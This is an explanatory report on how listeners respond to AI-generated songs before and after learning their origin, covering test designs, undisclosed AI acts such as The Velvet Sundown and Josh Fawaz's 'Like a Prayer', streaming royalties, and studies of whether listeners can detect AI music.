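# How listeners respond to AI-generated songs before and after they learn the origin

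## What counts as an AI-generated song, and how is listeners' reaction to one tested?

An AI-generated song is a recording in which a generative model produced the music, and usually the voice, from a written prompt or lyrics. Streaming services carry these songs alongside recordings by human musicians, and many listeners seem to save them without knowing that AI made them. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of the more than 53,000 people who joined the French streaming service Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey itself, which the polling firm Ipsos ran in eight countries, 74% of people who use streaming services thought they had none. Deezer's newcomers may not resemble the people Ipsos questioned, but if they did, at least 31% of listeners would have an AI-generated song in their playlists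 without suspecting it.

A popular claim is that people like AI-generated music until they learn its origin. Wu and Holmes (2026) open *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* with The Velvet Sundown, a "band" with AI-made songs and cover art that drew over a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025. In *When Music is Made by AI*, Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026) report experimental results that fit the claim. They also write in ProMarket that consumers enjoy and even prefer AI-generated music, but that their preferences shift when they learn what it is.

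Listeners' reactions to AI-generated songs raise two questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether listeners like these songs as much as human-made ones, or more, in *blind listening*, when they rate music with no information about who or what made it. The second is whether their rating of the same recording falls after *disclosure*, when they learn that AI made it, and by how much. This fall is the *label penalty*. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. Listeners might rate AI songs lower when they hear them blind and not care about the label, or they might find both kinds equally good and mark down anything labeled as AI, including recordings by people.

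### Kinds of AI involvement

AI-generated songs are usually made with a text-to-music generator, a model that learns from large numbers of existing recordings and turns a written description into new audio. Suno is one of the most prolific. A user who types "A synth pop song about having fun all night", the example prompt in Suno's *Make a song in Simple Mode*, gets a song in seconds. A second mode has a field for the user's own lyrics (Suno, *Can I use my own lyrics?*). The models Suno released in September 2026 also accept audio, images and video. According to *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026), a user can revise a finished track in plain words, for example by asking for a gospel choir in the chorus or changing a single word of the lyric.

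A person may write one sentence or work for several weeks to make a Suno track, so knowing which tool was used doesn't tell us what kind of song it is. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 listening studies and classifies songs by what the AI does. In full generation, the system produces a complete or nearly complete piece with little human intervention. In an AI-assisted song, people use AI for some parts, such as a harmony or an arrangement, and keep control of the whole. The boundary between the two is blurred, and the review places "co-creation" there, where a person repeatedly generates material, rejects most of it and rearranges the rest. Suno sells tools for both full generation and AI-assisted work. Its Studio, described in Suno's *What's New*, generates vocals, drums and synths as separate parts, which the user arranges on a timeline and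 exports to ordinary music software.

A machine can also perform music that a person wrote. Suno's Covers feature keeps a song's melody and renders it in a different style, and Suno suggests trying it on a recording of your own humming. He and Sun want researchers to distinguish AI performance from AI composition, because listeners may expect different things of a performer and a composer. For example, a listener may think a machine can write a decent tune but doubt that it can play one with feeling.

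Voice cloning reproduces a particular person's voice, so that they appear to sing something they never sang. Suno's Voices feature does this with the user's own recorded voice. By contrast, the makers of the song "I Run" admitted to using Suno to "transform" the voice of the real person who sang it into something unrecognisable, as The A.V. Club's *The only thing worse than bad AI music is good AI music* recounts.

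An AI persona is an artist profile with a name, face and biography that belong to no real performer. Spotify, which introduced a badge for such profiles in September 2026, states that the badge is about the artist's public identity and not about how the music was made. A persona could front music that people wrote and played, and a real person can release fully generated songs under his or her own face. (Suno has a feature called Personas too, but it only saves the vocals and style of a song for reuse.)

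Listeners accept some uses of AI in music more than others. In Wendel's survey, 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks. People asked about "AI music" in general will answer about whichever use they have in mind.

### How a stream becomes money

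A stream earns the same whether or not the listener knows what made the song. This matters because streaming brought in $20.4 billion in 2024, or 69% of the world's recorded-music revenue, according to ProMarket. Services such as Spotify pay rightsholders *pro rata*. Spotify takes its income from subscriptions and advertising, subtracts costs such as taxes, card fees and sales commissions, and divides the rightsholders' portion according to each one's share of the month's streams. It doesn't set a price per play. Spotify's *How is streamshare calculated?* (2023) gives the example of an artist with 1 in every 1,000 streams in Mexico, whose label or distributor receives $1 of every $1,000 in the Mexican pool.

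Suppose the pool for one month is $1,000,000 and listeners play 100 million streams. A band with 100,000 of them earns $1,000. Now suppose listeners also play 2 million streams of AI-generated tracks on top of their usual listening, and the pool stays the same size. The band still has 100,000 streams, but out of 102 million, so it earns about $980. This is what musicians mean when they say that AI tracks dilute the pool. If the AI tracks instead displace other music, total streams stay at 100 million, the band keeps its $1,000, and the whole loss falls on the artists whose songs people stopped playing.

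Taking money out this way doesn't require a hit. The economists point out in ProMarket that a million songs with one stream each earn as much as one song with a million streams, at least where the service pays from the first stream. This makes it attractive to upload many songs. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new deliveries on peak days, but that they account for only 1–3% of its streams. Deezer judged up to 85% of those streams fraudulent in 2025, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts, and it pays nothing for them. If 85% of the 2 million AI streams in the example were excluded, the band would receive about $997.

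Deezer's numbers may not apply to other services, because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason people hear so few of them. Some artists' organisations want to change how streaming services share out subscribers' money. Under the "user-centric" system that ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music* describes, each subscriber's money goes only to the music that subscriber played, so a fan who never played an AI track would pay nothing towards one.

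### Three designs for a listening test

In the simplest test, people listen to AI and human recordings without being told which is which, and researchers compare their responses. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) studied whether listeners can tell the two apart, using pairs of songs, one human-made and one AI-generated, in random order. The listeners were volunteers, recruited at first from a Brazilian university, and paid workers from the recruitment site Prolific. A blind test of liking has the same set-up but asks listeners to rate how much they like the songs.

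Such a test shows little more than how these particular recordings compare by ear. As He and Sun point out, an AI track and a human one may also differ in composition quality, performance, mixing, familiarity and fit with the genre. A researcher who compares the best of fifty generated songs with an average human one has partly decided the outcome. Results also age quickly. Blind tests of Suno songs from 2024 or 2025 used models that the company is retiring as it rolls out its September 2026 ones.

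Listeners who aren't told a piece's origin still form beliefs about it. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 32 of the 34 participants who preferred the AI-generated calm piece thought a human had composed it. Their preference may have come partly from that mistake.

In identical-audio experiments, researchers play the same recording throughout but call it human-made for some listeners or trials and AI-made for others. Only the label varies, so it must account for any reliable gap in the ratings. The meaning of that gap depends on whether a human or AI made the recording. He and Sun's review covers five experiments by Shank, Stefanik, Stuhlsatz and colleagues (2023) that used only human-composed music, and one by Chia, Hartanto and Tong (2025) that used eight AI-generated pop songs. The Shank experiments measure how an AI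 label affects ratings of human work, while the Chia experiment measures how it affects ratings of music that AI did make. Neither design can show how AI songs compare with human ones, because no listener hears both.

The measured effect of an AI label depends on what it is compared with. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) split 178 people into groups that saw an AI label, a soundtrack label or no label. Average liking was 2.87 with the AI label, 3.15 with the soundtrack label and 2.89 with none. The AI label had no detectable effect compared with no label, so the gap between the two labels is better explained by the soundtrack label raising liking than by the AI label lowering it. An experiment with only "human" and "AI" labels cannot distinguish a penalty for AI from a bonus for human work.

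The third design varies the true origin and the label separately, so that some listeners hear AI music under a human label and human music under an AI label. Here are four invented average ratings from such a crossed experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Label: "human-made" | Label: "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| **Human recording** | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| **AI recording** | 5.4 | 4.6 |

The effect of origin is the difference between the row averages (5.0 for the AI recordings and 4.8 for the human ones), a small advantage of 0.2 for AI. The effect of the label is the difference between the column averages (5.2 under the human label and 4.6 under the AI label), a penalty of 0.6. The AI label lowers the score of the AI recordings by 0.8 and that of the human recordings by only 0.4. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and it would mean that the effect of the label depends on what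 the music sounds like.

In these invented data, listeners like the AI recordings at least as much as the human ones under either label, and they rate any recording lower when it is labelled AI. A researcher who compared only the two correctly labelled cells, human music labelled human (5.0) and AI music labelled AI (4.6), would wrongly conclude that people like human music better. Adding a third column of blind ratings, with no label, would show whether the gap between labels comes from a penalty for "AI" or a bonus for "human".

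Wu and Holmes tested the effects of composer and label separately in an experiment with 300 people. They took four human-composed instrumental clips and used AIVA, a music-generation program, to produce a counterpart to each in the same key and tempo. Each participant heard every combination of actual composer (human or AI) and label (human or AI) twice. The main question was whether listeners imagined a story while the music played. They did so for 57% of the clips labelled as human and 50% of those labelled as AI, and the true composer made no detectable difference. However, the clips were short synthesised piano pieces, and imagining a story is not a direct measure of liking.

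### Before, during or after

Researchers also have to choose when to disclose a song's origin. A label shown before the music creates an expectation that can be wrong. According to the University of Dayton's summary of their experiments, Edelblum and Poe found that 88% of consumers say they prefer human-made music in the abstract, but that this preference disappears within 60 seconds of listening. Wu and Holmes put their label in the middle of the screen while each clip played, which is closer to seeing a tag in a streaming app. If disclosure comes afterwards, the listener already has an opinion and must decide whether to revise it. The "until" in the popular claim refers to this last case.

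Many experiments do not test whether individual listeners change their minds after learning a song's origin. In the soundtrack experiment, nobody in the AI-label group ever rated the songs without that label, so the experiment could not show whether anyone's opinion changed. It could only compare average ratings from different groups of people, and many patterns of individual ratings can produce the same difference. A penalty of 0.6 points could mean that the label lowers everyone's rating by 0.6, or that it lowers one listener in five's rating by three points and has no effect on the other four.

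To measure whether learning a song's origin changes a listener's opinion, a researcher has to have the same person rate the song blind, learn its origin and rate it again. A second group should rate it twice without being told, since a second hearing can raise or lower a rating by itself. Even then, some participants will guess what the researcher is looking for and adjust their second rating to match.

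## How have AI-generated songs found large audiences before listeners knew their origin?

In 2025 and 2026, several AI-generated songs got hundreds of thousands or millions of plays with no notice on the streaming page or on the air that AI had made them. The people behind The Velvet Sundown, Haven's "I Run" and Josh Fawaz's "Like a Prayer" eventually admitted using AI. The evidence is weaker for the singer Sienna Rose. It consists of a detection tool's result and an implausibly high rate of releases, and whoever makes her songs is anonymous.

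The best-known forerunner of these acts was a song with cloned vocals of Drake and The Weeknd, which an anonymous producer released in April 2023. Spotify and other services removed it after Universal Music Group invoked copyright, according to GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025). In The Ringer's *When AI Is Making Music, Where Do the Humans Fit In?* (2023), the musicologist Nolan Gasser argues that Drake's fans are inclined to like anything that sounds like him, even if they know it is fake. Most of the later acts invented their performers instead, which helped them remain available after their origin was revealed. Spotify forbids impersonating an existing artist, but GBH notes that a made-up band doesn't break this rule.

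### The Velvet Sundown

The Velvet Sundown released its first album on Spotify on 5 June 2025 and its second on 20 June. In *An AI Band Went Viral. So What?*, the music writer Dalla Riva thinks that user-made playlists were the main reason the band found an audience. The curators of many popular playlists list an email address or Instagram handle and will consider songs, sometimes for a fee. One playlist, "Vietnam War Music", mixed the band's tracks with songs by Creedence Clearwater Revival and The Rolling Stones. Someone who shuffled it would mostly hear the songs they expected and take the occasional unfamiliar track for an old song they had missed. Once enough people had let the tracks play, Spotify's algorithms would start recommending them to others. Berklee's *The Velvet Sundown* reports that Reddit users found the band in Discover Weekly, Spotify's automated personal playlist. Dalla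 Riva also suspects that the band's makers ran the playlists themselves, because a handful of accounts owned most of them, but he has no proof.

The band's page listed four members with names and instruments, including a "vocalist and mellotron sorcerer" called Gabe Farrow. The one hint was on X, where the band's verified account carried the line "Not quite human. Not quite machine." The Fader's *The Velvet Sundown's AI saga is 2025's weirdest music story* (2025) describes how Reddit users and Dalla Riva questioned whether the band existed, and how Deezer's page for the second album warned that some tracks might be AI-made. An Instagram account with obviously generated photographs of the four men then appeared at the start of July.

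On 2 July a man calling himself Andrew Frelon told Rolling Stone, as the band's spokesman, that it had used Suno. He had no connection with the band. He ran a fake X account in its name, and when journalists wrote to it by mistake, he played along to expose how poorly they check their sources. Dalla Riva's article quotes him as the band's representative. On 5 July the real band acknowledged that it was "a synthetic music project guided by human creative direction", with music and voices made with the support of AI. The often-repeated claim that it used Suno comes from Frelon.

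The admission did the band very little harm. Spotify kept the songs, and a third album came out on 14 July. GBH reported in August that a user who got one of the songs in Discover Weekly would still see no warning. The most popular song, "Dust on the Wind", had nearly 2 million streams after the third album, according to Berklee, and more than 3 million by 18 September, according to *AI impact on the music industry* (2025). Dalla Riva compares the band to Milli Vanilli, the pop duo who lost their 1990 Grammy when it came out that they had not sung on their hit album. This is the only time the Recording Academy has taken an award back.

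### "I Run"

Haven, a project of the British producers Harrison Walker and Jacob Donaghue, posted teasers of "I Run" on TikTok in October 2025, and the song was soon appearing constantly in many users' feeds (Beck, 2025, *The music industry is getting used to AI*). After its release on 29 October, Americans streamed it about 290,000 times from Friday to Monday, and more than 3.5 million times over the same days a week later. It reached number 11 on Spotify in the United States, according to CMS's *AI, voice cloning, and the future of music royalties* (2026).

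Many listeners thought they were hearing the British R&B singer Jorja Smith, and for a time Haven promoted the song with her name as a hashtag. Her label, FAMM, alleges that Haven's team used this confusion as marketing and asked Smith to appear on a remix only after the song had gone viral, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith's label FAMM seeks share of royalties*.

Smith ended the confusion by saying on TikTok that she wasn't the singer. Her distributor and two record-industry associations then sent takedown notices. Walker admitted that he had used Suno to turn his own singing into a woman's voice, with a prompt asking for "soulful vocal samples", but denied trying to imitate Smith's voice. FAMM also alleges that an AI trained on Smith's catalogue wrote the lyrics and melody, according to The Fader's *HAVEN. vs. Jorja Smith* (2025). If Walker and Donaghue's account is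 right, "I Run" is an AI-assisted song with an AI singer.

By mid-November the major streaming services had removed Haven's "I Run". Spotify cited its impersonation policy and paid no royalties on the streams. According to Songfacts' *I Run*, the song was in the top ten of a midweek update to the UK chart when the Official Charts Company suspended it. Billboard kept it off the US chart. Haven then hired Kaitlin Aragon, a singer whose unaccompanied cover had drawn over 700,000 likes on TikTok, to replace the Suno vocal. Her version came out on 21 November, reached number 9 in the UK and topped Billboard's dance airplay chart.

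Rightsholders and streaming services got the original removed while it was still rising, so its disappearance reflects impersonation rules and shows hardly anything about listeners' taste. The success of Aragon's version suggests that people liked the tune. In Australia, where both versions charted, the AI vocal peaked at number 8 and the human one at number 9. The comparison is weak because Aragon's version also had weeks of free publicity, but it gives no sign that the AI voice had put people off or drawn them in.

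### Breaking Rust and Sienna Rose

Also in November 2025, "Walk My Walk" by a country persona called Breaking Rust reached number one on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. The chart counts paid downloads, which so few people still buy that a few thousand sales can be enough for the top place. Reaching number one there takes a much smaller audience than it would on a streaming chart. The music press identified the act as AI-generated, and many people first heard of it through headlines about an AI song topping a country chart.

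Sienna Rose, whose biography presented her as an anonymous neo-soul artist, drew large numbers of listeners on Spotify in early 2026 with soft, piano-led R&B. One sign that she was AI-generated was the volume of music, at least 45 songs and ten albums between September and December 2025. Another was that the same name had earlier belonged to a white, red-haired singer-songwriter and then to a brunette, before it settled on a Black R&B singer. Deezer's detection tool also flagged many of the songs. After the R&B recordings caught on, the other two versions disappeared from most streaming services. It looks as if someone tried three personas on the public, which takes only a few uploads, and kept the one that worked.

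### Josh Fawaz's "Like a Prayer"

Josh Fawaz, an Australian DJ, released his dance version of Madonna's 1989 single on 14 April 2026. He had been posting songs online for years to little response, but he says he posted this one before going to sleep and woke to find his life changed. It entered the Australian airplay chart in May and reached number one in June. *AI Madonna rework was #1 on Australian radio charts* (Waworuntu, 2026) cites a report by the national broadcaster ABC that it stayed there for four weeks.

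The record has a woman's voice, but Spotify credited no singer. It listed Madonna and her co-writer as lyricists and Fawaz as the only performer, on synthesiser, with no mention of AI. Jenke (2026), in *The Creation Of AI-Generated Music Isn't The Biggest Problem*, also noticed that the copyright holder was Hallwood Media, which had signed one of Suno's most-streamed users the year before.

The producer Mitch Thomas, who records as Needs No Sleep, had questioned Fawaz's methods since May. He claimed that Fawaz's music was "generated entirely with AI", citing odd artefacts in the audio and a cut-off at around 20,000 hertz, which he took to be marks of generators such as Suno. On 23 June Fawaz told him to "stop having a little sook" and wrote that he used AI as a tool. Fawaz didn't answer the question about "Like a Prayer".

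*Josh Fawaz Adds AI Credit To Madonna Rework Following Backlash* (Jenke, 2026) reported that, after the ABC's investigation, the Spotify credits for the album version of "Like a Prayer" changed on 17 July to list generative AI for both vocals and drums. A week later, *Josh Fawaz's Suno Workflow Reignites Debate Over AI in Hitmaking* (Kennedy, 2026) described a video Fawaz had posted, in which he sings deliberately badly into a microphone and feeds the recording to Suno, which returns a smooth R&B vocal with a different tone and phrasing and an American accent. The video refers only to "some vocals to my songs", but together with the credits it leaves little doubt that the voice on "Like a Prayer" is AI-generated. Thomas's stronger claim, that Fawaz types a prompt and the software makes the track, remains an allegation. The credits still list Fawaz on drums alongside AI, and another person,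 Fadi Fawaz, on synthesiser. Madonna and her co-writer keep their songwriting royalties.

So "I use AI as a tool" was true and told listeners almost nothing, because the tool had supplied the lead singer.

The big radio networks kept playing the song after its credit changed. Green (2026), in *Australian Commercial Radio On AI Music*, reports that it was at number 3 the following week, with plays up 2% from the week before. Melbourne's Fox FM had played it 57 times. The small Capital Radio Network dropped it, and so did the Melbourne community station JOY 94.9, as Triana Butler and Alana Rosso discuss in the podcast episode *#N16 RADIO* (2026).

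The song had never done as well on the official charts as on the radio. At the start of August it was at number 91 on the main singles chart, down from a peak of 67, according to Jenke's *Banning AI From The Charts?* (2026). News reports made it sound more popular by citing the separate chart for Australian artists. It had spent 16 weeks in the top 20 of that chart and was still fourth on 25 August, according to McGuirk's Associated Press report, *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026). That same day the recording industry's association, ARIA (2026), barred wholly AI-generated tracks from charts dated 31 August onwards. Recordings in which AI plays a supporting role can still chart if they are "substantially human made". McGuirk reports that people must have written the song and performed the lead vocal and main instruments. A song with an AI lead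 vocal would seem to fail that test, but ARIA doesn't comment on individual recordings.

### How an unlabelled song travels

These songs reached people in situations where nobody asks who made the music. Someone who puts on "Good Mornings - Happily Positive Music To Start The Day", another playlist that carried The Velvet Sundown, wants music that suits a mood. If a track fits, they let it play, and the recommendation system becomes more likely to play it to other people. Whether a human made the track doesn't affect its recommendations unless the service checks for AI and adjusts them, as Deezer does.

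On TikTok, a song usually plays behind something else, such as a dance or a joke. By 12 November 2025, users had put the sound of "I Run" on more than 25,000 posts. Mixmag's *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* later reported over 503,000 videos with 1.95 billion views. People can hear a song repeatedly this way without visiting the artist's page, where a biography or a credit might raise doubts. Video can also supply false evidence of a human performer. In *Who's listening to AI music?*, Horder (2026) says his mother-in-law asked him to find tickets for a singer whose big concerts she had watched on YouTube. After more than 20 minutes of searching, he worked out that the singer had never performed any of them.

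Radio listeners have even less to go on, since there is no screen showing credits. In *AI gets a number 1 song*, Cridland counted 2,761 plays of Fawaz's song on Australian stations in one week, against 3 in the UK, 5 in the United States and one in New Zealand. The song also played inside Woolworths supermarkets and Bunnings hardware shops, and no presenter mentioned AI. A gap that wide between countries with similar tastes in pop must come from the few people who choose playlists, not from the recording. In Australia those people had an extra reason to play the song, because commercial stations have to play a quota of Australian music and Fawaz is Australian. During weekday daytime hours, the song made up 36% of all the Australian music on KIIS Sydney and 22% on Nova Sydney.

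This helps explain how a song could be the most-played in the country while peaking at number 67 on a chart based on streams and sales. Far more Australians heard it than chose to stream or buy it. Shoppers and drivers who heard it several times a week had no reason to wonder who was singing, and if they remembered it at all, it was probably as the Madonna song.

Covers are another way for AI-generated songs to reach large audiences. People already love the melody, so the AI only has to perform it acceptably. In January 2026, an AI-generated "Afro Soul" cover of "Papaoutai", a hit by the Belgian singer Stromae, became the highest new entry on Spotify's global chart, at number 168 with 1.29 million streams. Fawaz's album consists entirely of reworked songs by acts such as TLC, Oasis and Marvin Gaye.

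Song credits should reveal AI use that the other routes miss, but Spotify shows AI credits only when the artist has reported them through a label or distributor. In mid-July, the AI credit for "Like a Prayer" appeared on the album version but not on the single, which is the same recording. A listener who checked the single's credits could have concluded that no AI was involved.

### Curiosity after exposure

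The listener counts that made these acts famous include both people who liked a song without knowing its origin and people who came because of the controversy. This can matter a lot, as with The Velvet Sundown, whose audience grew after a Reddit post first called it a fake. The band had about 300,000 monthly Spotify listeners at the time of the post, according to Dalla Riva. MusicRadar's *There's not a shred of evidence on the internet* gave almost 350,000 soon afterwards, and Louder's *The 'popularity' of an AI-generated rock band was inevitable* gave more than half a million while the origin was still only suspected. The count had passed one million when the news agency AFP reported the band's admission in The Star's *'We're AI,' popular indie rock band Velvet Sundown admits* (2025).

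About 70% of the band's million monthly Spotify listeners arrived after the accusation, so the audience that could have been fooled was closer to 300,000. That is still a remarkable number for a band three weeks old. Not all of the later listeners came out of curiosity. Spotify counts anyone who played a song in the past 28 days, the second album was only a few weeks old, and the recommendation system may have kept spreading it. Press attention presumably also helped the band reach number one on Spotify's Viral 50 in several countries, which *Streaming the Unseen* (2025) places within a month of the debut. The Fader raises the possibility that some of the early plays came from bots, but Dalla Riva thinks this is unlikely.

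Streams of "I Run" are harder to divide into those before and after disclosure, because the argument about the voice was part of the song's success. Smith issued her denial in October, so by the time American streams jumped to 3.5 million in early November, many listeners were already playing the song to judge whether the voice was hers, a clone or somebody else's. Suspicion therefore preceded those streams, although Walker confirmed the use of AI only after the removals.

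Fawaz's song offers the clearest before-and-after comparison, because it had already topped the airplay chart when the press took up the accusations, and it stayed available afterwards. On 17 July, about thirteen weeks after release, it had a little over 38 million Spotify streams, or some 2.8 million a week. According to Novara Media's *AI-Generated Songs Banned From Music Charts in Australia*, it had 48 million by the chart ban at the end of August, or roughly 1.7 million a week since the credit changed. Dance singles usually fade after three months, so the slowdown could have nothing to do with AI, and streams would have fallen much further if listeners had rejected the song outright.

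### Songs that kept an audience

Xania Monet's songs charted in the autumn of 2025 while it was public that Telisha "Nikki" Jones, from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and has Suno generate the music. "How Was I Supposed to Know?" reached number 20 on Billboard's Hot R&B Songs and number 30 on its Adult R&B airplay chart, making it the first AI song on any of Billboard's radio charts. Another Monet song reached number 3 among gospel songs. Hallwood, the company behind Fawaz's recordings, won a bidding war and signed the act for $3 million.

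Monet's songs found an audience while their AI origin was public, which would be surprising if people liked AI music only when they didn't know its origin. This evidence has two limits. An origin can be public without every listener knowing it, and someone who heard Monet on the radio was no better informed than someone who heard Fawaz. Jones also gave the public a person to associate with the songs, and she wrote the lyrics herself. Monet's listeners could therefore accept the AI as the singer of a human's lyrics, which listeners to The Velvet Sundown could not do. Some of the loudest objections came from working singers, including Victoria Monét, who called Monet's resemblance to her "uncanny".

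Australian radio kept playing Fawaz's song, which set off an argument about what listeners want. Lauren Joyce, a former head of content at the company that owns KIIS, said she would have endorsed playing it. She argued that the track "earned its spins" and that nobody demands a disclaimer for synthetic guitars. Nic Kelly, a presenter on the rival Hit Network who kept the song off his own show, answered that listeners would care if they knew the same technology was threatening their jobs. Green's headline verdict is that radio doesn't care, and Jenke thinks the public doesn't either.

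The airplay doesn't fully support Jenke's conclusion. Airplay reflects the decisions of programmers, who had read the coverage, while most of their listeners hadn't been told the vocal was AI. A station could have tested Joyce's view against Kelly's by announcing the song as an AI vocal and checking whether people switched off. Australia's three largest networks kept playing the song and did not respond when Green asked about their AI policies.

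Kamyla Gooden, 26, told Beck that when "I Run" turned up on TikTok it "was just itching all the right chords", and that she began to wonder whether she might like electronic dance music after all. Then she learned about the AI and said, "well, now I don't like it at all!" She is one person quoted in a newspaper story about the controversy, so her case doesn't show how common this reaction was. According to Walker and Donaghue, people wrote and produced "I Run" and AI supplied only the voice, but that was enough to put her off the whole song.

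## Can listeners hear that a song is AI-generated, and do they like it when they do not know?

Kamyla Gooden liked "I Run" as long as she believed its singer was a person. How many listeners are in her position depends on how well people can hear that AI made a song. News reports often cite a survey that Ipsos ran for Deezer in October 2025, in which 97% of people failed a listening test. That figure measures something narrower than most of the headlines suggest.

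### What the 97% measures

The 9,000 participants were adults under 66 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the UK, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Wendel reports that they first listened to three tracks and decided whether each was fully AI-generated. AI had made two of them. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

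O'Brien explains in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* (The Verge) that participants passed only if they judged all three tracks correctly, so someone who was right about two counted as unable to tell the difference. Even a listener who judges each track correctly 80% of the time would fail this test about half the time, because the chance of three correct answers is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%.

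A person who flips a coin for each track has a one in eight chance of passing (½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%). If all 9,000 participants had done that, about 1,125 would have passed, but only about 270 did. That shortfall is too large to be luck, so they weren't flipping coins, but the low score isn't enough to tell how they chose their answers. Someone who hears no difference may well call all three tracks human, which always fails. Someone else may hear a difference and misread it. Since everyone judged the same three tracks, a single misleading one could have made most of them fail. If half the participants were right about each of two tracks and 12% were right about the third, about 3% would pass.

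O'Brien found some evidence that listeners misjudge whether a song is AI-generated. He played ten people the three tracks, which he had obtained from Deezer. One person identified all three correctly, and 43% of the individual judgements were correct. Several people said one song was so terrible, and so obviously AI, that they suspected a trap and guessed it was real.

The one-in-eight figure also assumes two possible answers per track, and Deezer's release doesn't list the options. If participants could also answer "don't know", someone choosing at random would pass only one time in 27, or 3.7%, which is close to the actual result. News reports disagree about the task. The Independent describes it as picking out the human song, which someone guessing would get right one time in three. Blue News' *Hardly anyone recognizes AI-generated music* (2025) says participants decided who made each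 song, which fits O'Brien's account. The release doesn't give results for each track, which would clear up much of this. Deezer's result supports the claim that hardly anyone sorted these three rock clips without a mistake, which is narrower than the statement in DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) that 97% "could not tell the difference".

In Wendel's release, 80% of participants agreed that fully AI-generated music needs a clear label. Among those who use streaming services, 73% wanted to know when a service recommends it to them and 45% wanted to filter it out. In the same group, 40% said they would skip it without listening, yet 66% said they would listen at least once out of curiosity, so at least 6% said both. Participants took the listening test before answering these questions. Its result surprised 71% of them and made 52% uncomfortable, which may have raised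 the demand for labels.

### How often listeners guess right

Tests that score each judgement separately give a better idea of what people can hear. *Echoes of Humanity* paired Suno songs that users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025 with recordings by independent artists from a 2019 collection, which predates Suno. The study kept the answers of 308 listeners who recognised Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a check question and knew none of the other music. Each listener judged four pairs, answering that AI had made the first song, the second, both or neither, or that they couldn't tell.

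Listeners named one song in the pair as AI-generated in 57% of answers, and 60% of those answers were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The remaining 43% of answers were all wrong, because every pair contained exactly one AI song. Counting those as well, listeners got 34% right. The same data can therefore make listeners look slightly perceptive or very poor at spotting AI songs, depending on which figure is reported.

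Listeners were better at identifying the AI-generated song when the two songs resembled each other. When the researchers paired songs at random, 53% of the answers that named one song were right, which is no better than chance. When they matched songs by genre and overall sound, 66% were right, rising to 75% for matched songs with lyrics. This is probably because a metal track and a pop track differ in so many ways that a listener can't tell which differences come from AI. Someone listening to a playlist is at an even greater disadvantage, because they have no similar human song to compare with and no reason to expect that one song in two is artificial.

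People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better in this test, as did those who already knew about AI music services. Older listeners did worse, and formal music education didn't help. When explaining their answers, listeners who were right were more likely than those who were wrong to mention the voice, the sound or the production, for example by saying that a singer seemed robotic.

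How well people identify AI music also depends on the generator. In *An Order-Complexity Model for Aesthetic Quality Assessment of Symbolic Homophony Music Scores* (2023), 15 volunteers told AI melodies from composers' melodies 91.3% of the time, but the AI melodies were close to random. Listeners in *SONICS* (2024) identified 82% of the songs from Suno v3.5, whose vocals often sounded mechanical, but only 23% of those from one version of Udio, a rival generator. By April 2025, James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review had generated songs in 12 genres, mixed them with similar human songs and quizzed his newsroom, whose average score was 46%. Longreads' *AI is coming for music too* (2025) quotes his finding that colleagues were wrong more often than right in a few genres, especially instrumental ones.

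These tests differ too much to plot a trend, but recent listeners clearly find it harder to identify AI-generated songs than the volunteers of 2023 did. All of them heard generators that newer ones have since surpassed. By the time of *Beyond Artifacts* (2026), researchers were studying Suno v5.5 and another generator, Mureka v9. Listeners have also had more practice since 2025, but they probably haven't improved faster than the generators. Software can do better than people, although *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) found several detectors near-perfect on familiar material and much weaker on unfamiliar music.

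Listeners are sometimes consistently wrong, as they may have been in Deezer's test. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* describes a September 2024 experiment with 152 people. Myndstream, a wellness-music company that employs one of the two researchers, wrote briefs for a calm instrumental and an upbeat one. Its composer and Suno each produced a one-minute piece from each brief, and the researchers used Suno's first attempt at each without editing it. About a third of the participants heard the four pieces without labels and said which they thought a human had composed.

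For the calm pair, 80.4% of this group took the human piece for AI and 76.5% took the AI piece for human. Only 13.7% got the pair right, compared with the half expected by chance, while 56.9% got the upbeat pair right. The composer used digital instruments, and soft synthesisers may sound artificial to people regardless of who plays them. The experiment had only one pair of pieces for each mood, so it can't show whether calm AI music generally passes for human or whether this composer's calm piece happened to sound machine-made.

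The newest test used trained listeners. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 short melodies to 71 music students in their third year or above. Chang, a composer, had written six of the melodies himself. Another six came straight from a small model that he had trained on his own vocal works, and the last six were outputs of the model in which he had changed up to 20% of the notes. All 18 used the same virtual instrument, so nobody could go by the quality of the recording. After each melody the students chose among three origins:

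| True origin | Guessed AI | Guessed collaboration | Guessed human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 31% | 36% | 32% |
| AI, revised by the composer | 32% | 37% | 31% |
| Human | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Students identified a melody's origin correctly 38% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Chang and Jing measured the link between true origin and guess with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link), and found a value of 0.095. Nearly all of that link comes from the human melodies, which students recognised somewhat more often than chance. The students could not tell the raw AI melodies from the revised ones.

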